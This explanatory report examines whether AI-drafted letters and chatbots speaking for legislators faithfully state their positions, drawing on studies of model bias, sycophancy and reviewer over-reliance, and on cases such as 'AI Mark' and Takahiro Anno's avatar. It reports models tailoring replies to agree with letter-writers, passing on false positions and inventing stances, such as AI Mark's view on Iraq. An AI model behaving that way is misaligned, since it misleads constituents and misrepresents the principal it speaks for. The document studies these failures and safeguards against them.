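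Both of the large models that Kreutner and colleagues used voted for all but four of the 47 proposals when they had no politician to imitate. When imitating members, their best model still predicted too many votes in favour. Drafts for a member who opposes what most of her colleagues support are therefore the most likely to need correction. On contested questions, the error may instead lean towards the model's own default position, as it did when Fulay and colleagues asked models to weigh voters' long-term interests.

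### Old statements and wrong ones

A model can misstate a representative's position by relying on a record that is on topic but out of date. Search programs typically look for passages similar in meaning to the query, so if a member changed her mind about a bypass between a 2019 letter and one from last month, a query about the bypass may return either letter. Liu and colleagues' method ranks a legislator's records by similarity to the new bill, so a close match from years ago can rank above a looser one from last month.

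The wording of a question can affect a model's answer as much as its subject does. Dormuth and colleagues used two different wordings to ask the chatbot Wahl.Chat whether the AfD wanted the federal police to use automated facial recognition at railway stations. The chatbot answered one version by saying that the party opposed it, citing a demand to keep surveillance to a minimum. It answered the other by saying that the party wanted the most modern search technology, which could include facial recognition. Both answers may well have been based on real manifesto passages.

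Once a model has been given the wrong passage, there is little reason to expect it to flag the error. In one test, Peters and colleagues replaced a party's position with that of its furthest ideological opponent. The models' scores stayed within about one percentage point of normal, so they mostly passed on the false position as the party's own. That counts as success on a benchmark of faithfulness to the supplied text, but it would be a failure for an office whose search had just returned a colleague's letter. The models also performed well when the researchers hid the right passage among four similar but irrelevant ones, although Peters and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of general robustness.

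The models handled conflicting passages less well. In the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever position came first, while Claude mentioned both but covered neither fully. This order effect did not appear in the Dutch test, so it may have depended on the parties or the material. For newer parties, the models tended to merge the two positions into one that nobody held. They might do the same with the positions of a newly elected member, about whom they also have little information.

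A complete file can also be out of date. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* warns that historical records may be a poor guide in events such as the pandemic or the collapse of Credit Suisse. After a shock like that, a model could accurately quote a member's old statements on bank rescues and still misstate her current views. These tests give good evidence on how models treat the passages they receive, but it is unknown how often an office's own search returns an outdated or wrong passage.

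### Leaning towards the letter

A constituent's letter usually argues for something, and a sycophantic model may write a reply that seems to agree with it. Supporters and opponents of a proposed bypass could then both get replies suggesting that the representative is on their side, even though no one in the office decided to tailor the message.

A model speaking for a representative may drift towards the views it is shown, though the evidence for this is indirect. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which people rated statements about immigration or fuel, saw other participants' ratings and could change their own, but with 12 models standing in for 341 of the participants. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the models moved towards the views shown to them more consistently than the real people had, and in eight of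 those the difference was statistically significant. However, the models were open, many were small, and they were given only each person's demographic details and personality scores. A model given a representative's voting record might shift less.

Kreutner and colleagues gave their models more political detail, but some predictions still changed with the speeches the models read. In the main test, each model read speeches for and against a proposal before predicting a member's vote. When the researchers rewrote the speeches to argue the opposite side, predictions for centrist members hardly changed, but those for far-left and far-right members switched to "against" much more often. Differences in style between the real and rewritten speeches might explain part of this.

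If letters work like speeches, a persuasive constituent can most easily shift a model's account of a member's positions when that member's views are furthest from the model's default. To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same position record with pairs of letters on opposite sides, then ask people who had read only the replies where the member stood.

### What the model read earlier

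Letters other than the one being answered may also affect a draft. If an aide works through a week's campaign mail in a single session, dozens of letters stay in the model's context, the text it draws on when it writes, and most of them may argue for the same position.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether reading long texts changes the views that models state. They put 51 political questions to six models, had them read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive figures, and asked again. Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18% and GPT-5 changed about 14%. When GPT-5 did its own research on the same subjects, it changed fewer than 2%, so its shift after reading was probably not just random variation. The shift grew as the models read more of two conservative texts, but mostly appeared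 early with two progressive ones.

GPT-5's much larger shift of 55% came after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety. Constituents' letters rarely apply that much pressure. The models were also stating their own views, and a model that has the member's vote on file has less scope to shift. Context effects are therefore most likely to matter where the member's record is sparse, because the model has to supply more of the position itself. Starting a new session for each letter would remove most of the problem, although assistants with lasting memory may carry some of it over.

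### Claims taken for granted

In the sentence "I will keep working to restore trust in our local police", the member promises work, but the sentence also assumes that trust has been lost, which the member may dispute. Linguists call this kind of background assumption a presupposition. It is easy to miss because readers checking whether a sentence is true tend to look at what it asserts.

A model can misstate a representative's position by accepting a false assumption in a constituent's letter. If a man asks what the member will do now that she has broken her promise on the bypass, a reply that begins "I understand your disappointment that I broke my promise" concedes that she broke it. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) put 882 questions with false assumptions about German parties to GPT-4o and two small open models, three times each, and had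 people read all the answers. One question asked whether voters resented the AfD's lack of support for permanent border controls between EU states. The AfD does support them, but Llama-3-8B replied that many voters had been angry. Lachenmaier and colleagues conclude that models have serious trouble rejecting such premises. They did not tell the models to look for false premises or give them documents to check the premises against, but a representative's office could do both.

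Models also add assumptions of their own. In *ChatGPT for President!*, Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025) compared speeches by French and Italian politicians with speeches that ChatGPT-4 wrote. Both presented loaded claims as common knowledge. The politicians often did this with a label, as when Giorgia Meloni promised to smash "the Euromonster", a phrase that assumes such a monster exists. ChatGPT relied more on stock phrases with verbs of change, such as "start" or "restore".

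An aide is likely to notice the Euromonster but read past a phrase like "restore trust", which assumes that trust has been lost. Garassino and colleagues consider the differences hard to spot with the naked eye. Their study shows that such assumptions are common in one older model's speeches. They did not test whether politicians would have agreed with these assumptions, so the study can't show how many would count as errors of fidelity in a letter.

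### When sent letters become evidence

If an office gives a model its approved letters to work from, those letters will soon include some that a model drafted. Suppose none of the letters on file mention a new runway, and a model drafts one saying, as a guess, that the member opposes it. An aide approves the letter and the office files it. The next time a model drafts a letter about the runway, it will have a signed letter to draw on, and will probably repeat the position without the doubt that the original guess deserved. An aide who checks the second draft against the file will find the first letter supporting it.

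The loop in which a model repeats errors from its own earlier drafts is inferred from effects that researchers have tested separately. Models guess when they lack evidence, and they usually repeat a false position when the supplied text contains it. Geng and colleagues come nearest to testing the whole loop, but their models read other people's arguments rather than a growing file of their own drafts. The loop may also end if a constituent complains or the member reads a letter and corrects it. Small exaggerations might build up from letter to letter, but only until the position sounds as firm as it can.

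Deleting the runway letter would not fully undo the error, because the constituent still has a copy and may hold the member to it. It is easier to keep guesses out of the evidence. The Swiss system in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* bases each agent's statement of its lawmaker's position on the lawmaker's recorded vote and doesn't let the agent infer a position. An office could follow the same principle by storing votes and the member's own statements apart from model-drafted letters, and by noting which of those letters she had read.

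## Can an office catch unfaithful drafts before they are sent?

The usual safeguard against all these errors is to have a person read every draft before it goes out. That helps only if the reader notices where the draft departs from the representative's position and corrects it.

Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to an office's routine, reported in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*. They had 120 Americans who listed politics as a hobby play legislative staff and each answer three emails from constituents. Forty wrote unaided, 40 could request single sentences from GPT-3, and 40 could click a button for a full draft.

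People given full drafts took 8.5 minutes on average to finish all three replies, compared with 16.4 minutes for those who wrote unaided. Single-sentence suggestions saved almost no time because people took so long to choose between them. At those speeds, an office that gets 500 emails a week would need about 24 staff hours to answer them with full drafts and 46 without.

In the group given drafts, about 76% of the text in the replies came from GPT-3. Participants left 26% of the drafts unchanged and discarded only two of 120. Their replies were shorter than those written unaided, at 88 words compared with 116. Fu and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged the right length from the draft. If so, an aide may be slow to notice what a draft leaves out.

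The study doesn't show that participants missed any errors. Fu and colleagues chose topics that were not overtly polarising, and participants had no particular legislator's record to check the drafts against, so leaving a draft alone was often reasonable. Other people rated the edited drafts more helpful than GPT-3's raw ones, and rated both more helpful than replies written without GPT-3, but a helpful letter can still misstate a legislator's position.

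GPT-3 is obsolete, and people may edit better prose less. Writers using 2025 models in a study by Röttger and colleagues changed only 23% of drafts, compared with 74% here, though their task was different.

Doctors, who have used AI drafts to answer patients for several years, seem less willing to accept them as written. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots, doctors used the drafts little, nearly always needed to edit them, and did not consistently save time. A 2026 Dartmouth study found that drafts often ran too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. But doctors reply in their own names about their own patients, while an aide replies for a representative and may know less about her views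 than a doctor knows about a patient's medication.

### Do people notice when a draft is wrong?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers knew which figures were wrong, so they could count the errors people missed. Participants who had to supply the right figure after flagging a wrong one made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than age or any other demographic characteristic.

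An aide who must rewrite every letter he objects to has the same reason not to object. Letting him reject a draft with one click and pass it to someone else would probably help. The finding on attitudes is awkward for offices because the staff most eager to run an AI drafting system may be the worst people to check its output.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

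Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias, and its strength varies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who have no stake in the tasks and earn more by hurrying. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. The radiologists are an exception, but Beck's participants, and perhaps Fu's, may have been less careful than an aide whose job depends on the letter.

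Even careful readers tend to miss small errors. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written audio descriptions of videos. They could recover obvious omissions, but most left in some subtle mistakes. For example, one draft described a circle around the centre of a neuron when the video showed it around a different part of the cell. "I won an exemption for small landlords" is a similarly subtle mistake, because she did propose the exemption and only the verb is wrong.

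Polished writing may also invite less scrutiny. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts without being told who or what had written them. On average, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts than in the human-written ones, and they saw the AI-written ones as closer to ready for submission. Some of those abstracts may have needed less work. Still, an aide who checks a draft more closely when its prose is rough would lose that cue with an AI draft.

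### Can a draft change the reviewer's mind?

A reviewer checks a draft against his own idea of what the representative thinks. If reading the draft changes that idea, he may approve a letter he would otherwise have rejected.

AI suggestions can change people's own opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others got suggestions from GPT-3 on how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue one side. People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

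Their answers to a later survey also shifted. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The average shifts were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. Convenience explains only part of the effect on the posts, because people who spent four to six minutes writing also leaned towards the assistant's side, though less than those who rushed. When the assistant contradicted a writer's own opinion, only 30% of writers noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

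A follow-up with 2,582 people found similar shifts on more divisive issues, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. The researchers tried warning people beforehand and telling them afterwards, but "nothing helped," the information scientist Mor Naaman told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Röttger and colleagues' warnings about exaggeration also had no detectable effect.

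Interviews for *Reactive Writers* suggest why people don't resist AI suggestions. Nineteen people watched replays of their own writing sessions and explained their thinking. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in full control because they could always delete what they didn't like. An office that promises a human has the final say relies on that person to delete unfaithful sentences, but people seldom delete a sentence that seems reasonable.

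It is unclear how far this applies to an aide. The assistants were deliberately one-sided and interrupted people who were still working out what to say. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the preprint of the follow-up, reports that live suggestions influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as static text, so a finished draft would probably influence an aide less. The experiments also measured people's own opinions, and nobody seems to have tested whether a draft changes an aide's belief about what the representative thinks.

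Reading a draft could plausibly change what an aide remembers of the representative's views, at least on minor issues. Suppose he only half remembers her view on extending the rent cap. A draft that confidently says she supports an extension may settle his memory, and he will then find that the draft agrees with it. Even a small effect matters, because it always pushes him towards the error he is supposed to catch.

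If the representative reviews the draft herself, it may persuade her, and it will then match what she thinks by the time she signs it. Calling that letter unfaithful would be odd, but a constituent might reasonably mind that she got her opinion on rents from a program for answering mail.

As a simple precaution, an aide can identify the representative's position before reading the draft. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI recommendation reduced over-reliance. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. An office's software could ask the aide to pick the representative's position from a list before it displays the reply. This would take a few seconds per letter, but after a few hundred letters the aide may well start clicking without thinking.

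### How many wrong letters would get through?

Nobody has published an error rate for a real office's drafts, or the share of errors that its staff catch. But the arithmetic is simple, and assumed figures show what is at stake. If an office produces N drafts a week, a share e of them misstate a position, and review catches a share c of those, then

wrong letters sent = N × e × (1 − c)

With 500 drafts, an error rate of 2% and a reviewer who catches half, that is 500 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 5 wrong letters a week, or about 250 in a working year. The result depends heavily on the two unknown rates:

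| Drafts that misstate a position | Wrong letters a week if review catches 50% | If it catches 80% | If it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5 | 1.25 |

The error rate and the catch rate may not be independent. People who search for rare things, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss a larger share of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. If reviewers of letters behave the same way, better drafts will help less than an office expects. Suppose the error rate halves to 1% and the catch rate falls from 50% to 40% as a result. The office then sends three wrong letters a week, instead of the two and a half it would have sent if the catch rate had stayed at 50%.

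Spotting a gun on an X-ray is very different from spotting a false promise in a letter, and the low-prevalence effect may depend on feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments, including one on road hazards, where the effect appeared only when people learned how they had done. Aides seldom learn whether a letter they approved was accurate, so they may escape the effect, but they also get little chance to improve.

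An average of five a week may also be misleading, because errors come in clusters. If the record is wrong about one bill and 100 people write in about that bill, the office could send 100 wrong letters that week and none for months afterwards. A form letter can spread an error in the same way, but an office can spend an hour checking one form letter, while spending an hour on each of 500 drafts a week would take a dozen full-time staff.

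### Giving the reviewer something to check against

An approved position record would let the aide compare a draft with something more reliable than his memory. An entry for the representative who voted for the rent cap might look like this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What she did | Proposed an exemption for small landlords, which failed; voted for the three-year cap |
| Approved wording | "I voted for the cap, although I had wanted to exempt small landlords" |
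| Reasons given in public | None on file, so give none |
| Extension of the cap | No public position, so neither state nor imply one |
| Approved by | The representative |
| Review when | Anyone introduces a bill to extend the cap |

The approved wording probably does the most good. If the software inserts the approved sentence unchanged and the model writes only the text around it, the representative can again approve a position once and have that approval cover every letter that uses it, as with a form letter. An aide still has to read the rest, because a line like "I was proud to stand with tenants" in the next paragraph would undo the careful wording.

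The software should show the entry beside the draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check. A link to the recorded vote does that, while a paragraph in which the model explains why the draft is faithful only adds claims that the reader has to take on trust.

Reviewers also need to see all the material the model was given. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, one AI draft mentioned chili sauce, a detail from the video's YouTube description, which the editing screen didn't show. Similarly, an aide who can't see the old press release a sentence is based on can't quickly tell whether the model made the sentence up.

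If the record contains no position on a question, the system should not write one and should send the email to a person. Building this rule into the software is safer than relying on an instruction to the model, because models often fill gaps with information from their training. Before drafting starts, a program could match each question in the email to an entry in the record, and stop if any question has no match. The system will still sometimes match the wrong bill, or answer the question about the vote and overlook the one about the extension.

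An office can test the rule by deleting entries from the record and submitting letters on those subjects, much as Peters and colleagues removed the passages that stated parties' positions. It should also count how often the system refers a letter to a person when the record does contain an answer, because a system that refers every letter will never misstate a position but won't save any time.

### Testing the drafting system

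An office could check whether its own system tailors replies to a constituent's views by giving it paired letters from opposite sides of an issue. It might write 20 pairs, each on a different issue, with the two letters alike in length and tone. People who see only the replies would then mark where the representative stands on Röttger and colleagues' scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour).

If readers put her at 80 on the rent cap after reading the reply to a tenant and at 55 after reading the reply to a landlord, the 25-point gap would be a clear sign of tailoring. The landlord's reply can reasonably say more about the failed exemption, but both replies should leave the same impression of what she did and what she thinks. One participant in Fu and colleagues' study complained that most of GPT-3's suggested sentences began "I agree!", and a paired test would quickly expose that habit.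 It would miss an error that appears in both replies. If readers put her at 80 both times but she would put herself at 60, the system would pass the test while overstating her view.

An office can catch some of those shared errors by comparing drafts with past letters. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a similar tool for medicine, which compares AI drafts with real replies from health professionals. The researchers applied it to 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors, and used it to evaluate drafts by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

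A legislator's office could test the system on emails that staff answered before the office adopted AI. It would hide the staff replies, since the system might otherwise copy them and get a perfect score, and have the system draft new ones from the position record as it stood on the date of each reply. Someone would then compare each draft with the staff reply claim by claim, including the position taken and any promises made. Counting shared words isn't enough, because "I voted for the cap" and "I voted against the cap" differ by only one word. When the two versions disagree, the staff reply may be the one that is wrong.

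The representative could also mark the sentences she wouldn't sign, as in the test suggested earlier for human-written replies, but without knowing which letters AI wrote. The office could mix 20 AI drafts with 20 replies by aides, in the same format, and have her write down where she stands on each issue before she reads the letters. Hiding the source matters because Beck and colleagues found that people's attitudes to AI affect how well they spot its mistakes. Including the aides' letters gives the office a human error rate to compare with the system's.

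A representative who reads forty letters can detect a large problem, such as drafts that regularly overstate her support, but not a small difference in error rates. By the standard formula, she would need to read about 1,140 letters of each kind to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% error rate from a 4% one, and no representative will do that. So an office should use her time on judgments only she can make, mainly about how strongly she holds a position and why, and let staff check votes and dates.

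### Testing the reviewers

The office also needs to know what its reviewers miss. Airports test baggage screeners by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners immediately when they spot one. An office could similarly add altered drafts to the review queue, as long as the software prevents anyone from sending them.

If reviewers caught 20 of 40 planted errors, the office's first estimate of the catch rate would be 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) suggests what kinds of error to plant. Its alterations to manuscripts included changing numbers, strengthening claims beyond what the results supported and reversing the direction of an effect. In a letter, the last two could mean changing "supported" to "strongly supported" and "voted for" to "voted against".

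Planting errors may also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added extra displays that always contained one and pointed it out afterwards. In another experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra displays had contained it. So an office that plants only reversed votes may train its aides to catch reversed votes but not invented promises.

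An office could instead have a second aide read each draft. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. If two aides each caught half the errors independently, the five wrong letters a week would fall to two and a half. But both would probably miss the subtle errors, and the office would pay for two readings of every draft.

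Another AI model could do the second reading far more cheaply. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools check them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93 because different systems found different errors. An office that adds an AI checker should choose a different model from the one that writes its drafts.

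All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A letter that reports the representative's vote but leaves out her failed amendment has the same kind of fault. A checker might catch more of these omissions if the office gives it the position record and a list of the facts that every reply on the subject must include.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could determine whether such a checker is useful. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the 490 faithful drafts in the office's week, it would raise about 25 false alarms and catch at most ten real errors. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid, and a staff member who finds nothing wrong with most flagged letters may soon ignore the flags.

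### How many clean drafts are enough?

Suppose the office checks a random sample of drafts and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, each draft would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that all *n* would be clean is 0.99 to the power *n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the office needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

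It therefore needs 299 clean drafts in a row. Twenty clean drafts in a supplier's demonstration are weak evidence, since a system that gets one draft in 20 wrong would still produce 20 clean ones more than a third of the time.

A single error in the sample raises the requirement to 473 drafts. Even a good system, with a true error rate of 0.5%, would have only about a 22% chance of passing the stricter test of 299 drafts without an error.

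The calculation assumes that the checker catches every error. If he catches only half, as in the earlier example, a draft with a 1% chance of being wrong has a 0.5% chance of being found wrong, and the office needs 598 drafts with no errors found instead of 299. Comparing 299 drafts closely with the record is better than counting letters that passed ordinary review.

The sample must also resemble the real mail. If all 299 letters are about one bill, they mostly test one entry in the record. Letters on subjects where the record is thin need their own sample, because models have to guess more on those subjects and a low overall error rate could hide a high one there.

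An office that passed the test would still need to review its drafts. If it sends 500 letters a week, an error rate just under 1% still means almost five unfaithful drafts a week. The office would need to check 2,995 drafts, or about six weeks of its mail, and find no unfaithful ones to show that the rate is below one in a thousand. It would have to start again whenever the supplier changed the model.

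## What happens when a chatbot answers as the representative?

All of these checks depend on someone reading a draft before the constituent does. A chatbot that talks to the public in a representative's name removes that step. If it attributes to her a position she has never taken, the office finds out only after the constituent has heard it, if at all.

### Mark Sewards and "AI Mark"

The best-documented case is the chatbot that Mark Sewards launched in August 2025. Sewards became Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley in 2024 and received more than 6,000 messages in his first three months, according to Miller's *Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself*. Neural Voice, a start-up in his constituency, built the bot for free. The company's chairman, Steven Endacott, stood for Parliament in 2024 as the human behind "AI Steve", which was supposed to form policies from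 its conversations with voters. Sewards wanted something more modest, a clever voicemail that could answer casework and policy questions while his office was closed.

Sewards later explained in *What 'AI Mark' taught me about the realities of the new technology* that the bot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. He and Neural Voice gave it his stances, his speeches and his usual answers to casework questions. West Leeds Dispatch's *MP Mark Sewards launches AI version of himself* also lists his social media profiles and his past letters to constituents about policy. Software turned the caller's speech into text for the model, then read out the model's answer in a copy of Sewards's voice, based on about two hours of recordings. The material was a decent record of his positions for someone who had been an MP for only a year, but there was a lot he had never spoken about.

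Callers heard "Hi, I'm AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley", which identifies the speaker as both an AI and the MP. The bot told Miller that it did not replace Sewards's own contact with constituents and would pass their thoughts to his team. When Miller asked whether it ever disagreed with the real Sewards, it replied that an AI has no disagreements and that its role was "to represent the views and policies of Mark Sewards". Susan Oman, who studies data and AI at Sheffield, warned in the University of Sheffield's *Will Artificial Intelligence weaken trust in politicians?* that people may not realise they are talking to a bot. That seems unlikely for anyone who heard the greeting, but a recording shared without the greeting could easily mislead people.

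On the bot's launch day, a journalist spent an hour with it for PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*. Most of its policy answers followed the Labour line. It also said that Tony Blair's decision to go to war in Iraq had divided the party and damaged public trust. Sewards himself had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He told PoliticsHome that the bot had drawn on his policy positions and other responses he had given it during setup.

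The Iraq answer was mild: it did not call the war a mistake, and Sewards may agree with all of it. But he had said nothing on the subject, either by choice or because he had never needed to, and a caller would have heard a view on it in his voice. If his explanation is right, the bot inferred that view from related material, much as Wahl.Chat guessed the FDP's position on heating.

The bot also gave sillier answers, including a haiku about Nigel Farage, a drag name for Sewards and a Tinder profile for him, although he is married with children. Sewards mentions the haiku and the dating profile in his account but not the answer about Iraq, which mattered more for fidelity because people could mistake it for a policy.

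The bot also sometimes said too little. It refused to discuss Donald Trump or the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and told Miller it had no information about which issues mattered most to Sewards's constituents. It had no answer when Miller asked about the timetable for recognising a Palestinian state, although Starmer had recently announced that Britain would recognise one in September unless Israel met certain conditions. Declining to answer is usually right when the record is empty, but here the government had a public position that nobody had added to the bot's material.

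After PoliticsHome's test, Sewards restricted the bot to a set list of local and national issues. He kept tightening the limits over thousands of conversations, until the bot responded only to key phrases. He found that useful conversations required looser limits, but loosening them even slightly made another Tinder profile more likely. With the tightest limits, the bot worked rather like a set of form letters, in that someone could approve each answer in advance, but a caller who didn't use the right phrase got no help.

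The bot saved no time, because Sewards read every transcript to make sure he hadn't missed a constituent's question. Checking drafts would have been about as much work, and it would have let him fix wrong answers before callers heard them. With the bot, he could correct a wrong answer only by getting back in touch with the caller.

The thousands of conversations are also a poor measure of demand, because most of the traffic came from social media and some people spent hours trying to break the bot, including one in Ukraine who tried and failed to make it endorse a repressive regime. Constituents got answers about potholes, street lighting and housing, though Sewards doesn't say how many used it. Mike Reader, the Labour MP who drafts with ChatGPT, told PoliticsHome that the bot was "more of a branding exercise". Sewards concluded that the technology had real potential, "even if that's all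 it is for now".

### Takahiro Anno's avatar

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without a party. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, report that an AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream. That is about one every three minutes, day and night, too many for anyone to have approved individually. Viewers typed questions under the YouTube video, and the avatar answered in a synthetic version of Anno's voice, according to *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election*. The outside developer who wrote the notes guessed that the system looked up passages in the manifesto and had a general model such as GPT-4o write the answer. Older voters could also phone a clone of Anno's voice, according to a speech on the transcript site SayIt.

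A manifesto is a better source for such a bot than an MP's speeches and letters, because its purpose is to set out positions and the candidate can correct it. Anno published his on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to each other's code, and invited the public to suggest amendments. He decided which to accept, and took 87 during the 2024 campaign. One amendment, to publicly fund vaccination of pregnant women against the respiratory virus RSV, was in his platform within a day. As long as the avatar used the current text, it drew on positions Anno had personally approved.

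The livestream was also public, so a journalist or a rival could have caught an invented promise, whereas Sewards's callers each heard their answers alone. But nobody seems to have compared the avatar's answers with the manifesto, and the 8,600 questions it answered include any it answered incorrectly.

Anno came fifth out of 56 candidates. The winner, sitting governor Yuriko Koike, had also released an official AI version of herself, as SoraNews24's *Governor of Tokyo releases official AI version of herself* (2024) reported. In July 2025 Anno won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament with a new party, Team Mirai. A Team Mirai election leaflet (2025) advertised a "policy AI" that took voters' questions by phone.

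The party's later app, Mirai Gikai, has a page for each bill before parliament. The page shows the party's stance, if the party has one, and includes a chatbot that answers questions about the bill. This seems safer than a chatbot that speaks as the politician. An MP's office could display approved positions as fixed text and use the chatbot only to explain what a bill would do. The chatbot could still get the bill wrong or imply a stance, but it wouldn't have to work out what the MP thinks.

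### Would callers notice a wrong answer?

People might spot an invented position because it doesn't sound like the person. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which panellists answer questions from the audience. They took 520 answers from episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021 and had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions while impersonating the same panellists. Beyond its training data, the model had only the first paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article. Half the panellists were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and medical experts.

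In June 2024 a representative sample of 948 British adults judged the answers on five-point scales, without knowing that AI had written some of them. One group saw single answers with the speaker's name, a second saw the real answer and the imitation side by side, and a third saw single answers with the speaker's biography. On the measure in the table, 0 means neither version tended to score higher, and 1 means every difference favoured the imitation.

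| How participants saw the answers | Authentic | Relevant | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One at a time, with a biography | 0.25 | not asked | not asked |

Participants found a real answer clearly less authentic when the researchers attributed it to a different, randomly chosen panellist. They therefore had some idea of what each panellist would say, rather than believing whatever they read, and the imitations matched that idea better than the real answers did.

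Yet participants also judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answers. Herbold and colleagues closely read 50 of the pairs judged to differ. In 13, the imitation took a different stance from the real person. In another 14, only the model had addressed the question, and in two, only the panellist had. If those 50 pairs are typical, about 13% of all the imitations took a different stance, though the sample is small and the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 19%. How closely an imitation matched the real answer made almost no difference to how authentic people found it.

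This makes sense, because participants could not look up what a panellist thought. They could judge only whether an answer was the kind of thing such a person would say, and a model that knows someone's party and career can easily produce an answer like that. If a Labour MP has broken with her party on a question, the standard Labour answer will still sound authentic coming from her, and it might sound more like her than her real answer does.

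The imitations probably also benefited from being more polished. The panellists were speaking live, and they dodged questions more often than the model did. The model hardly ever used phrases such as "I think", which panellists used a lot, but nobody seemed to mind their absence. Participants who knew a speaker well gave ratings similar to everyone else's, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

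The 13% is not an estimate of how often a representative's own bot would be wrong, because GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and Sewards's bot had far more information than a paragraph from Wikipedia. A fuller record should reduce the errors, but it would not help callers recognise the ones that remain.

### Dean.Bot and the rules on imitation

Sewards and Anno both chose to have a bot speak for them, but it is less clear whether Dean Phillips did. Phillips was a Minnesota congressman running against Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. In January 2024, voters could talk aloud with a bot imitating him at Dean.Bot. The start-up Delphi had built it for We Deserve Better, a super PAC, meaning a campaign group that may support a candidate but must not coordinate with him.

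OpenAI suspended Delphi's account within days, according to NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024). OpenAI said its rules "disallow political campaigning, or impersonating an individual without consent". *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* (2024) points out that the super PAC's bot broke the second rule if Phillips had not agreed to it, but if he had, he might have broken campaign finance law.

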